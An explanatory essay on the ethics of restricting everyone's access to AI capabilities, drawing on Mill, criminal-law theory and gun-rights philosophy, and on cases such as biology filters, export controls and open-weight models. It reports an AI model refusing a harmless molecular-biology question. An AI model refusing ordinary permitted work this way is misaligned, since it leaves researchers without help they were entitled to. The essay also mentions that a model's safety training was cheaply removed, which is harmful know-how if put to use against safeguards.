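# Restricting everyone's access to AI capabilities because a few might misuse them

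## What the objection says and what counts as a restriction

Some AI capabilities are useful to almost everyone who wants them, but a very few people could use them to cause harm. Companies and governments have begun to withhold such capabilities, fully or partly, from everyone. Critics object that this burdens innocent people because of what someone else might do. People made the same objection earlier to restrictions on firearms, encryption and research on dangerous germs.

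In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, about a step in preparing clinical samples. When laboratories sequence the DNA in a patient's sample to look for microbes, most of the DNA is the patient's own. One remedy is to add saponin, a soap-like plant compound that bursts the human cells, and an enzyme that destroys the DNA they release. Quick wanted to know how saponin acts on the cell membrane and why the method works best in a salty solution. The model refused on biosecurity grounds, as Constantinides and Quick recount in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). It was a single question, and every other model they tried answered it, including Anthropic's Opus 5.

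Refusals like this happen because much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, often through the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains the controls on another of the company's models, gives two examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can therefore word a request as ordinary research, and a system that sees only the request has little evidence of the person's intent.

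The objection, at its strongest, is that taking a useful thing away from Quick punishes him for a crime a stranger might commit. Quick has harmed nobody and intends no harm. If somebody else chooses to build a weapon, Quick has no part in that choice and no way to prevent it. And because criminals can use nearly everything that honest people find useful, a rule that allows this once has no obvious limit.

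### Mill on poisons and beer-houses

The objection usually starts from the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. The principle covers both legal penalties and what Mill called the "moral coercion of public opinion". Mill based it on utility, broadly understood, rather than abstract rights, so it involved weighing consequences from the start. He also said that a danger to others is necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient. His wording leaves some doubt about whether the harm must come from the person whose liberty society restricts, so later scholars have distinguished two versions of the principle.

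Mill comes closest to the present dispute in the fifth chapter of On Liberty, where he discusses the sale of poisons. He says the liberty at stake is the buyer's, not the seller's. He grants that government may act to prevent crime as well as to punish it, but he thinks the power to prevent is far easier to abuse, because almost any legitimate freedom could fairly be said to make some offence easier. When someone is visibly preparing a crime, both officials and private persons may step in. A ban on poison would be right if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and restrictions "cannot be imposed in the one case without operating in the ...".

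That leaves a choice among regulations, and Mill judges each by how much it burdens the honest buyer. He sees no burden in a warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would be too burdensome, because it would make the article "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He accepts a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact kind and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer has no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Mill takes the idea from contracts, where the law requires signatures and witnesses so that there is evidence if a dispute arises later, and he uses Jeremy Bentham's name for it, "preappointed evidence". The register delays an honest buyer by a few minutes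 but makes it much harder for a poisoner to go undetected.

A register does little against a buyer who doesn't care about being caught, a problem Mill does not discuss. It also provides evidence only after somebody has used the poison. That may be tolerable for single murders, but it is much less clear that it would be for an attack that kills thousands. Much of the modern disagreement is about whether it would be.

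He is readier to restrict people who have given cause. He thinks the law should leave drunkenness in general alone, but may place someone once convicted of violence while drunk under a restriction that applies only to them, and penalise them for getting drunk again even if no violence follows.

Mill's remark about beer-houses is close to the modern objection. He would let the authorities confine the trade to sellers of known respectability, regulate opening hours, and withdraw the licence of a house where breaches of the peace recur or where criminals meet to plan. But he opposes cutting the number of houses to make drink harder to get, which he writes "exposes all to an inconvenience" because some people would abuse the facility. The remark helps today's critics less than it seems to, because the abuse Mill has in mind is mainly the drinker's own intemperance, and much of his complaint is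 that the policy treats working people as children. Where beer-houses lead to offences against other people, he accepts controls on everyone who keeps one.

### Punishing, restricting and declining to supply

Critics of restriction speak of penalising the innocent, but this phrase can refer to punishing people, restricting them or declining to supply them, which are quite different. Punishing a person means imposing a penalty for something they did, and it carries blame. Restricting a person means using power to stop them from doing or obtaining something, or to make it harder, with a penalty for anyone who disobeys, but it doesn't accuse them of anything. Declining to supply a person means only keeping back what one has, which leaves them free to look elsewhere. Mill recognises all three. He separates the preventive function of government from the "punitory" one, and he counts "avoidance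 by other people" among the responses open to society even towards conduct that harms nobody else.

A state ban restricts everyone it covers and compels suppliers to stop supplying. It punishes only those who break it, but some of them will have done nothing harmful apart from breaking it, and the complaint about punishing the innocent is strongest in their case. A licence restricts people until they qualify. The state punishes anyone who goes ahead without one, and an applicant who is refused is as restricted as under a ban.

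A company that refuses a request is declining to supply something. Anthropic did not accuse Quick of anything or stop him from asking elsewhere, and he got his answer there. The harm principle fits such a case poorly, because the company did not use the kind of power over him that worried Mill, and a seller may have many reasons for not selling. The principle fits better when buyers have fewer alternatives. Mill's argument for leaving sellers free assumes that buyers are equally free to supply themselves elsewhere, and buyers lose that freedom if only one or two firms offer a capability, or if all the firms refuse the same requests.

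A government and a company can also act in combination and burden people whom neither meant to burden. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. American customers, whom the order did not cover, therefore lost access because the company declined to supply them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

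### Five forms of restriction

A ban forbids something to everyone. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the prohibition binds the companies that sell such systems and anyone who uses one for that purpose, but a provider may still market a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such output. The ban targets a use with hardly any innocent form, and few AI capabilities have harmful uses that are so easy to separate from legitimate ones.

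A licence is permission that someone must get in advance. The export-control order of June 2026 required Anthropic to have one to export two of its models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the order, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them.

Providers can keep access open while recording who does what. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose such a record for AI systems of middling capability. Students and the general public could still use weaker models anonymously, but researchers and businesses who wanted these stronger systems would have to register, prove their identity and let the provider log their use. Toh and Jain want an identifiable person to be accountable for what happens, which is also Mill's reason for the register of poisons. If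 providers only keep a record, an honest user loses only privacy and a little time. Toh and Jain would also let providers cut users off, and would reserve the most capable systems for vetted organisations.

A filter admits everyone and blocks particular requests. Fable 5, for example, works alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. When a classifier detects biology that Anthropic regards as risky, it sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly stops. It also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin, because it judged that the margin justifies refusing them.

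Delayed or limited release means a developer holds a capability back for a time or gives it only to a chosen group. In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while the public got Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. A trusted access scheme gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the general public. OpenAI is building one for biologists, and concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". It admits selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. Such a scheme resembles a licence granted by a company instead of the state. It also resembles the doctor's certificate that Mill rejected, because users must prove their good standing beforehand and at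 their own expense. A capable researcher outside any such institution may have no way to do so.

### Open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on someone controlling access to the model. For a hosted model, that is the developer, which runs the model on computers it controls and lets people send requests to it. The developer can monitor how people use the model, tighten the filters, close an account or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that the model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model and run it, and the developer no longer controls who does.

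Publishing a model's weights has benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so poorer research groups and countries depend on published weights to study such systems or adapt them, for instance to languages that large companies neglect. Users can also run a published model on their own machines, which lets them keep sensitive data to themselves.

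But nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

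This matters more because open-weight models are capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work demands, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag the leading closed models by less than a year on general benchmarks.

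Anyone who wants to restrict what an open-weight model can do therefore has to act before publication, by removing dangerous material from the training data, delaying the release or cancelling it. A later ban would have to reach every private computer with a copy. This also weakens the case for refusals by hosted models wherever an open-weight model is good enough for the job. Open-weight models gave Quick the answer that Opus 5.5 had withheld, and they would have given it to an attacker too.

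Defenders of restriction reply that the objection applies to harms of ordinary size, where a society can let everyone have a useful thing and punish the few who misuse it. Anthropic argues in defence of its filter that a single misuse of biology could be catastrophic. If one person might kill a great many people, and no later punishment could repair the harm, then burdening innocent people beforehand may be the lesser wrong.

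## Moral arguments about limiting people for what others may do

Calling such a burden the lesser wrong assumes that it is a wrong, which some philosophers of criminal law would deny. They think the state can ask people who endanger nobody to follow a rule meant to stop others, and does them no injustice if the rule works and burdens them little. Other philosophers, most of them writing about guns, think such a rule violates rights, and that only a benefit far larger than the harm it does could excuse it.

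### Two harm principles

Much depends on which harm principle one starts from. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that writers since Mill have conflated two of them. Under what they call the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it wrongfully harms or endangers others. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to do so if criminalising it would efficiently prevent harm to others, whether or not the conduct is itself harmful. Mill gives both in one paragraph of *On Liberty*. He makes his well-known statement about prevention, then adds that the conduct society wants to deter must itself be likely to hurt somebody. On either principle, the drawbacks of a law or the availability of a better way to prevent the harm can still outweigh a good reason to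 criminalise.

Joshua Quick's question about saponin endangered nobody, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to stop him from asking it. The Harm Prevention Principle might give one if refusing everyone who asks such questions prevented some attacks.

Duff and Marshall's main example is drink-driving. English law makes it an offence to drive while unfit through drink, and a separate offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body. An unfit driver endangers people. So, in a sense, does a driver who is over the limit and doesn't know how the drink has affected her, just as someone who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road drives dangerously even if nobody is coming. But a few drivers know, perhaps from tests, that this much alcohol leaves them unimpaired. They commit the second offence without taking any unreasonable risk with anyone's safety. The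 same is true of a woman who keeps a gun without a licence and knows she is as safe with it as any licence-holder. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish these people. A limit or licence that binds everyone, like most broad restrictions, can therefore be justified only by the Harm Prevention Principle.

Over-inclusive rules forbid harmless instances of an activity along with harmful ones. Legislators have reasons for writing them, as with drink-driving limits. Careless drivers would not heed advice to drive carefully, and careful drivers would not learn from it how much they can drink. An exception for anyone who can safely exceed the limit would appeal most to overconfident drivers. Duff and Marshall therefore defend the strict rule in two steps. First, the state regulates, which accuses nobody of anything, and it tells the safe driver frankly that she must obey because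 the system would not otherwise control other drivers. Second, if the rule prevents harm and its burden is reasonable, she has a civic duty to obey it, and the state may punish her for breaking it. Her wrong is a breach of duty to her fellow citizens, so the state need not pretend that her driving was dangerous.

This argument depends almost entirely on the burden being reasonable, and Duff and Marshall do not offer a way to measure that. A speed limit delays a skilled driver by a few minutes, but a rule that stopped her from driving at all would need a different defence. They consider letting expert drivers earn an exemption through an advanced test, but see two difficulties. Drivers would still have to take the test, which would cost money, and if they paid for it themselves, the rich could buy their way out of a rule that still bound the poor. Trusted access schemes for AI have the same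 two difficulties.

### Remote harm and fair imputation

People who worry about AI tools are usually worried about remote harm, which follows from a person's conduct only if something further happens. Andreas von Hirsch, a theorist of criminal law, distinguishes three kinds. The conduct may be generally dangerous but safe in a particular instance, as when someone drives safely after drinking. It may do damage only when many people do it, like tipping rubbish into a river. Or the harm may depend on somebody else's choice, as when a man leaves a gun and ammunition in his car and a thief takes them and shoots someone.

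AI misuse is most like the example of the gun in the car, because in both cases a criminal has to decide to commit a crime. But the man in that example supplied the weapon, whereas nothing Quick learns about cell membranes reaches an attacker. Quick and the attacker only want the same thing from the same supplier. That puts Quick closer to the safe driver, who is connected to dangerous drivers only because one rule covers them all.

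Von Hirsch's answer to remote harms is fair imputation, the requirement that a harm be properly chargeable to a person before the state criminalizes that person's conduct because of it. He developed it with Andrew Simester in their book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), which Ferzan (2013) reviews at length in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. They begin from a standard analysis that weighs the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, then checks that the law would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression. They object that this analysis treats liberty as just one more factor and gives no way to decide how much it should count. So where the harm depends on another person's choice, they add the condition that it counts against me only if I have some "normative involvement" in that choice.

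Urging someone to commit a crime or advising them how to do it counts as normative involvement, but doing something that others might copy does not. Simester and von Hirsch judge products by their core function. A car has plenty of legitimate uses and a military flamethrower has none, so a person who supplies a flamethrower endorses, in effect, what it is for. In borderline cases, they think the law should apply only if the supplier intends a criminal use. By this test, an app built to make sexual images of people without their consent is close to the flamethrower, while a general model that answers questions about biology is close to the car.

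Legal theorists have used the requirement to criticize laws unrelated to weapons. Baker's *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* applies it to laws against begging. According to the "broken windows" thesis, a person who sits and begs signals to criminals that nobody is policing the area. A state that bans begging for this reason punishes beggars to deter burglars and muggers with whom they have no dealings. Cornford's *Indirect Crimes* argues that such laws are unfair because they make my freedom to do something valuable depend on whether other people meet their moral obligations. Cornford still thinks that what others are likely to do has some bearing on what we ought to do, which seems right, since someone who leaves a loaded gun on a playground bench can't excuse it by saying that a child chose to pick it up.

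Ferzan accepts that normative involvement can make a person answerable for someone else's crime, but questions why it should be the only thing that can. A prisoner who hands another inmate a blade, knowing that he will stab a guard with it, may not want the guard hurt and still seems responsible. Ferzan quotes the philosopher Michael Moore, who says that nobody has a "moral privilege" to send a jogger across Central Park at night for cigarettes. On Ferzan's view, responsibility depends on whether the risk someone creates is unjustified, given their reasons for creating it. Ferzan admits that this doesn't solve the problem, but moves it to the question of which risks are justified. It also brings back the weighing of risks against reasons that Simester and von Hirsch had hoped to constrain.

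### The breaking point

More broadly, Ferzan argues that lawmakers have stretched the harm principle until it hardly limits what they can prohibit. Almost any act might eventually lead somebody to cause harm, so a principle that requires only eventual harm cannot restrain a state bent on prevention. Preventive offences are one sign of this. If a man buys a crowbar intending to burgle a house, the state can act on his intention. But if it forbids everyone to possess burglar's tools, whatever they intend, it punishes people on a forecast of what they may later choose and treats adults as if they could not be trusted to control themselves. Ferzan would let the state stop a man who has formed a criminal plan and begun to act on it, but distinguishes this from punishing him before he has put anyone at risk.

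Ferzan also objects to over-inclusive rules, which restrict even people who would act safely. Ferzan asks why Mario Andretti, the racing driver, must keep to 55 miles an hour on a road where he could safely go faster. Simester and von Hirsch give four answers. Legislators must choose between restricting too many people and restricting too few. Drivers misjudge what is safe. Everyone gains from the rule, so it is selfish to exempt oneself. Other drivers rely on the limit, so even an expert is dangerous at 80. Ferzan rejects all four. The first would equally allow courts to lower the standard of proof and convict more innocent people in order to convict more guilty ones. The second is a reason to guide drivers, but not to punish one who judged correctly. Calling Andretti selfish assumes that the rule should apply to him, which is the point in dispute. Reliance matters on a crowded road, but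 Ferzan argues that the state should then punish the danger he caused there. A driver who runs a red light with nobody in sight endangers no one, so the state has nothing to punish.

So a legislature may be justified in passing an over-inclusive rule if it can do no better, but a court is not justified in punishing someone whom everyone knows to have been safe. Duff and Marshall would reply that she did breach a duty, and that the court punishes her for that. How convincing this reply is depends on whether a safe person has such a duty, which Ferzan doubts.

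This disagreement matters less for AI than it first appears to. When a filter wrongly blocks a biologist, she loses an answer, but nobody convicts or blames her. Ferzan's objection has much more force against a law that criminalized possessing or publishing a model. But Ferzan also suggests that a rule-maker who cannot identify the safe people in advance can give them a way to show afterwards that they were safe. This applies to filters too, where it would mean giving blocked users an appeal that somebody reads.

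### Huemer's argument against a gun ban

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes probably the most careful case that restricting innocent people violates their rights in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), a four-part argument about a ban on all private firearms.

Huemer's argument about guns starts from the presumption that people have a prima facie right to do as they like unless there is some positive ground for denying it. A prima facie right carries weight, but strong enough reasons can override it. Huemer finds no ground for denying a right to own a gun. Owning one harms nobody by itself, and we do not normally forbid an activity just because it makes a wrong easier, when committing the wrong still takes a separate decision. He also finds that the risk of accidents is not excessive. About 77 million Americans owned guns when he wrote, and firearm accidents killed roughly 0.3 people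 in every 100,000 a year, a fiftieth of the rate for car accidents. Huemer grants that the state cannot tell in advance which owners will turn violent. That might be a reason to override the right, but it does not show that people have no prima facie right to own guns.

Huemer bases the weight of the right to own a gun on self-defence. He imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for a gun by the bed, but an "accomplice", who need never have met the killer, grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Taking someone's gun is normally theft, but here it is nearly as bad as murder, because it stopped the victim from preventing her own death. Huemer argues that a gun ban does the same to everyone who would otherwise have saved themselves with a gun. It makes no difference that the state acts long before the attack, since an accomplice who took the gun a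 day earlier would be no less guilty. Nor does it matter that the state cannot know who will die. Someone who ties up a family of five where wolves roam, expecting the wolves to eat one or two of them, is not excused by not knowing which ones.

The third part is an old example about punishment. A judge knows that a defendant is innocent of a crime that carries a mandatory death sentence, but the public is sure of his guilt, and if the judge acquits him, several people will die in riots. Most people think the judge must acquit. On this view, rights limit what each of us may do to others and are not a quantity to maximise, so the judge may not violate one person's rights even to prevent several equally serious violations.

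Huemer then combines these points into an argument against gun bans. It is wrong to murder one person to prevent several killings. Taking away someone's means of self-defence, with the predictable result that they die, is comparable to murder, so it is also wrong to do that to prevent several killings. Doing it to many people at once, as a gun ban does, is no better. A ban is therefore wrong even if it prevents several times as many killings as it contributes to. To be justified, it would have to save many times as many lives as are lost because of it. Huemer doesn't say how many times. If the figure were ten, a ban that left 100 people to be killed would have to save more than 1,000.

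Anyone who thinks that only consequences matter will reject the verdict about the judge, so the argument won't persuade them. For those who accept the verdict, the standard also shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to infringe a right. That person has to show a large benefit, and uncertainty about the benefit counts against them. In 2003 Huemer thought that private guns probably did more good than harm. In a later paper, *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, he regards the evidence on what gun laws achieve as inconclusive, and takes this to be enough to defeat a ban. Applied to AI, the standard would rule out restrictions whose effect on misuse nobody can estimate, at least where they infringe a weighty right.

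### Does a ban make each person safer?

Nicholas Dixon, another philosopher, replied to Huemer that gun crimes violate rights too, and that the state has a duty to protect its citizens from them. He argued that if a ban prevents more rights violations than it causes, the rights on the two sides at least balance. Huemer answered with a variant of the judge's case, in which a sheriff can prevent riots by framing an innocent man. The sheriff may not do this, even though the rioters will violate more people's rights than he would and protecting the town is his job. Similarly, a lifeguard's special duty to save swimmers does not allow her to force bystanders into dangerous water.

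Dixon and Jeff McMahan make a more damaging reply, which questions whether a ban violates the right of self-defence at all. In *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, McMahan (2015) uses the example of prisons. Prisoners live among unusually violent people, guards cannot be everywhere, and the state denies prisoners any weapon. If the logic of gun rights were correct, the state would be violating their right of self-defence every day. McMahan thinks it does not, so long as each prisoner is safer with guards and no guns than he would be if all prisoners could have guns. Self-defence matters because physical security matters, so a policy that makes a person more secure serves the purpose of the right. McMahan therefore thinks Huemer chose the wrong analogy, and that a ban is like a third party who disarms both the attacker and the victim and then protects the victim.

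Huemer objects that although a gun ban reduces the average person's risk, many individuals do not become safer. For example, a woman's violent, estranged husband may outweigh her by 70 pounds, and the police may not be willing to post a car outside her house. If the law disarms them both, she is at his mercy. A defender of the ban could reply that the state does not know who these people are, so given what it knows, the ban lowers each citizen's risk. Huemer answers with a case called Opaque Framing, in which a sheriff tries to prevent riots by fabricating evidence against the owner of a car with a certain number plate, without knowing who that is. This makes any given villager less likely to suffer from riots, and that villager is very unlikely to own the car. By the defender's reasoning, the sheriff has violated nobody's rights. Huemer thinks this absurd, since framing a man is wrong whether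 or not the sheriff knows who he is.

Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), agree with Huemer that a ban makes some people less safe, but they think ignorance can matter after all. They borrow a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Runaway trolleys are heading down six tracks. Each track has one person shut inside a suitcase, either on the rails or on a footbridge above them. Five are on the rails and one is on a bridge, but an onlooker cannot tell which. Pushing the suitcase off a bridge stops the trolley below. At any one track, a push has a five-in-six chance of saving the person there and a one-in-six chance of killing them, so anyone who cared about that person would push. But if the onlooker ought to push at each track, she ought to push at all six, although she knows that doing so will kill one person and save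 five. The argument does not require the number of people saved to be many times the number killed.

Crummett and Swenson argue that a government that takes away guns is in the onlooker's position. If a ban makes people safer on average, and the government cannot tell who will be worse off, it need not meet Huemer's standard. Where it can tell, it should make exceptions, and they favour licensing people who can show a special need, such as those who live far from any police station. They claim only that the self-defence argument does not rule out a ban, not that a ban would save lives.

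The analogy has a gap. Pushing a suitcase may save the person it puts at risk, whereas taking a woman's gun protects other people from her, and she would be safest if the government disarmed everyone else. Another case is meant to close this gap. Abby and Bob are each under attack, and each is about to receive the wrong gun. If nothing changes, each has a 25% chance of surviving. Swapping the guns would give each a 75% chance. Giving both guns to Abby would raise her chance to 90% but cut Bob's to 5%. The swap seems right, even though it takes from Abby a gun that would have helped her. She can't complain that she didn't get both, because that would have been unfair to Bob. On this account, a policy respects each person's security if it is the best for them among the policies that are fair to everyone.

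I find it hard to say that either side wins outright.

The Opaque Framing case, in which a sheriff frames someone to calm a crowd, remains awkward for Crummett and Swenson because the sheriff could also say that he lowered everyone's risk. The best answer is probably that his plan requires a victim, since he calms the crowd by convicting someone. A gun ban does not require anyone to be defenceless, and would work just as well if no former owner were ever attacked. Crummett and Swenson also allow that people may have reasons to mind the state knowingly killing them, as it would in a lethal medical experiment, beyond their reasons to mind dying.

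### Judging people as a group

Lester Hunt, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, writes in FEE's *Why Gun Control Is Unjust* (2017) that restricting everyone's access to guns means "penalizing the innocent for things that others do". He has some sympathy for limits on cars, because every trip pollutes the air no matter who is driving. But the revolver he inherited from his father has never hurt anyone. An ordinary question to an AI model is like the revolver, since it does no damage unless someone misuses the answer.

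This rests on a distinction between type-risk, the risk that a whole group such as gun owners imposes on the population, and token-risk, the risk that one particular person or company imposes. Hunt draws the distinction in a book written with the philosopher David DeGrazia, and Mises Wire's review *The Philosophy of Gun Control* explains it. Hunt holds that only token-risk can justify coercion, except perhaps if society were collapsing into mob violence.

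Supporters of gun control can point out that the law already acts on type-risk, the risk posed by a group rather than a particular person, and that most gun owners approve. American law disarms released felons as a group, although most of them would probably never shoot anyone. This ban is better explained by the higher risk of harm from felons as a group than by the idea that they forfeited the right by their crimes. A felon who has served his sentence gets back his right against unlawful searches, and the ban also covers people whose crimes involved no gun. Drink-driving laws rest on the same reasoning, since most drunk drivers get home without an accident. A legislature can hardly avoid thinking about groups, because letting millions of people buy guns will almost certainly lead to some deaths, even though each purchase carries only a small chance of harm.

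Hunt accepts laws that keep guns from children and from people with relevant criminal records, so he cannot object to every restriction based on type-risk. His objection still matters here because the users of an AI model are simply the public, while felons and drunk drivers belong to groups whose risk is well above average, and most of them joined those groups by something they did. Gun laws for felons support keeping a dangerous capability from people with a history of violence, if a provider could identify them. That precedent does not by itself support keeping the capability from everybody, and it gives little support to a rule like the American order of June 2026, which sorted people by nationality.

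### From guns to tools for work and knowledge

Huemer's argument is so severe because it concerns self-defence. The accomplice is almost as guilty as a murderer because the victim dies for lack of the gun. By contrast, when a model refused to explain saponin, Quick lost some time and got his answer elsewhere. Even a researcher who never got an answer would seldom face the kind of danger that the woman with the violent husband faces.

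Some uses of AI come closer. A hospital's security team may need a model to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a similar model does, and a laboratory may need one to identify an infection in time to treat it. If a restriction predictably led to deaths in such cases, Huemer's points about delay and unknown victims would apply, and it would make no moral difference that nobody could name the patients. But the deaths would have to result from the restriction, and often the team has another tool that is nearly as good. Huemer considers it less wrong to take away a person's most effective defence when others remain than to take away their only one, but still seriously wrong.

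For everything else, a weaker form of the argument applies. Huemer says similar reasoning covers other rights, including the right to one's chosen recreation, so the benefit of overriding them must be very much greater than the harm to the person who holds them. Research and learning surely deserve at least as much protection as target shooting. Asking a question and getting an answer also involves free expression, which Simester and von Hirsch treat as a limit on what the state may criminalise. Yet a large multiple of a small harm may still be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter wrongly refuses ten million requests a year and that each refusal wastes ten minutes of someone's time. The loss comes to about 190 years, a little more than two lifetimes of 80 years. If the benefit had to be ten times the harm, the filter would need to save about two dozen lives a year. Many believers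 in rights would refuse to add minutes up into lives, and for them the filter would be easier to justify. The calculation also leaves out the research that refusals prevent, which could easily be the larger loss.

The reply from the suitcases applies less well to AI. In the gun case, people lose some security and gain some, so it makes sense to ask whether each is safer on balance. A biologist who loses a research tool instead gives up part of her work for a slightly smaller chance of dying in an attack. The provider also knows roughly who will bear the burden. Crummett and Swenson concede that their argument would not easily justify taxing the rich to help the poor, because a government that knows who the rich are cannot claim to be acting in their expected interest. Biologists are similarly easy to identify when a filter blocks biology. Unlike the rich in that example, they share in the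 protection, so a restriction might still be in their interest if the danger is great enough. But defenders of the restriction have to show this for biologists in particular, not just for the average user.

### Whether the argument binds companies

Huemer holds that the state may not violate any right that a private person may not violate. In this respect his argument applies equally to companies, which have no more licence than a government to violate rights. But it is hard to say what right a company violates when it refuses a request. In Huemer's example, the accomplice takes a gun that the victim already has. McMahan notes that defenders of gun rights typically claim a right that nobody take their gun or prevent them from acquiring one, but do not claim that anyone must provide one. On that view, a company that merely declines to supply an answer violates no right.

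The comparison with the accomplice gets stronger the more a refusal resembles taking. A government that forbids a company to serve its customers comes between a willing seller and a willing buyer, so the presumption of liberty applies fully to its order. Trying to make people delete an open-weight model they had already downloaded would be even more like grabbing the gun. A company that withdraws a model on which people have built their work falls between these cases and a simple refusal. It takes back only its own service, but it may have encouraged people to rely on it, and they can reasonably expect notice.

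Under fair imputation, the company's position also differs from its customers'. Simester and von Hirsch count advice on how to commit a crime as normative involvement in it, and a company whose model coaches a poisoner is much closer to the poisoning than Quick could be. The company will rarely know which of its users is the poisoner, so it lacks the intention that criminal law usually requires of an accomplice. But on Ferzan's broader test, it would be answerable for any risk it had no good reason to take. It therefore has its own reason to refuse some requests, apart from any duty to police its customers. Helping many honest people with their work is, however, a good reason to take some risks under the same test. A company that refuses far more than the danger warrants may violate nobody's rights, but its customers can still fairly complain that it has given their work too little weight.

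## Moral arguments that mass-casualty harm is different

Even the philosophers who argue hardest against restricting innocent people accept that rights can be overridden to prevent a large enough catastrophe. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer says that a sheriff may not frame an innocent man to prevent riots, but should do so if it would somehow prevent World War III. Mises Wire quotes Hunt as making an exception for "catastrophic social collapse".

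Huemer's exception covers a disaster that has not happened yet, while Hunt's seems to cover only a society that is already falling apart, since he adds that we obviously don't live in one. A government that fears mobs can wait until they form before it takes anything from peaceful citizens. But once somebody has released an infectious disease, it is too late to restrict the tools for making it. Hunt would have to widen his exception to cover the attacks that defenders of AI restrictions fear. Huemer's already covers them if the danger is large and likely enough, so he and those defenders disagree mostly about how large and how likely it is.

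### Threshold deontology

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Threshold deontologists agree until the harm at stake becomes large enough, and then they judge the act by its consequences. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, uses Michael Moore as his example. Moore thinks nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that at some larger number the torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory.

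The main rival to the threshold view is absolutism, which has to accept some terrible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* uses the case of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and an absolutist must likewise rule out the torture even in this case. The entry considers six ways for a deontologist to deal with such cases and finds only absolutism and thresholds plausible.

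A fixed threshold for overriding a right requires the same amount of disaster whatever the right at stake. A sliding threshold requires less to justify a small wrong than a large one, so treading on a snail needs less justification than treading on a baby. The sliding version suits AI better because the burdens range from one refused question to a ban that stops a laboratory's work, and a mild filter can be justified without a threat to civilisation. Some philosophers also apply thresholds to permissions, so that a person normally free to pursue a project must give it up if the results would be terrible enough. On this view, a developer may have a duty not to publish a model's weights even if publishing them would violate nobody's rights.

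Huemer's own standard is a ratio of benefits to costs, which has one practical advantage over a fixed number of lives. A policy that saved ten lives a year would reach a threshold of 1,000 after a century, however heavily it had burdened people in the meantime.

### The bomb in the garage

Hardly anyone thinks a private person may keep an atomic bomb, even in peacetime. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Dissenting View on Guns*, a scientist called Bobby builds a working one in his garage as a trophy, with no plans to attack anyone. The usual libertarian arguments for owning guns all apply to him. He made the bomb from materials he owned. A sign on his lawn threatening to set it off would keep burglars away, and he has a shelter to run to. A tyrannical government would also hesitate to bother him. Yet surely he may not keep the bomb, because the risk to everyone else is too great. The post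 takes no side on gun control, and concludes that people should settle the question by weighing costs and benefits.

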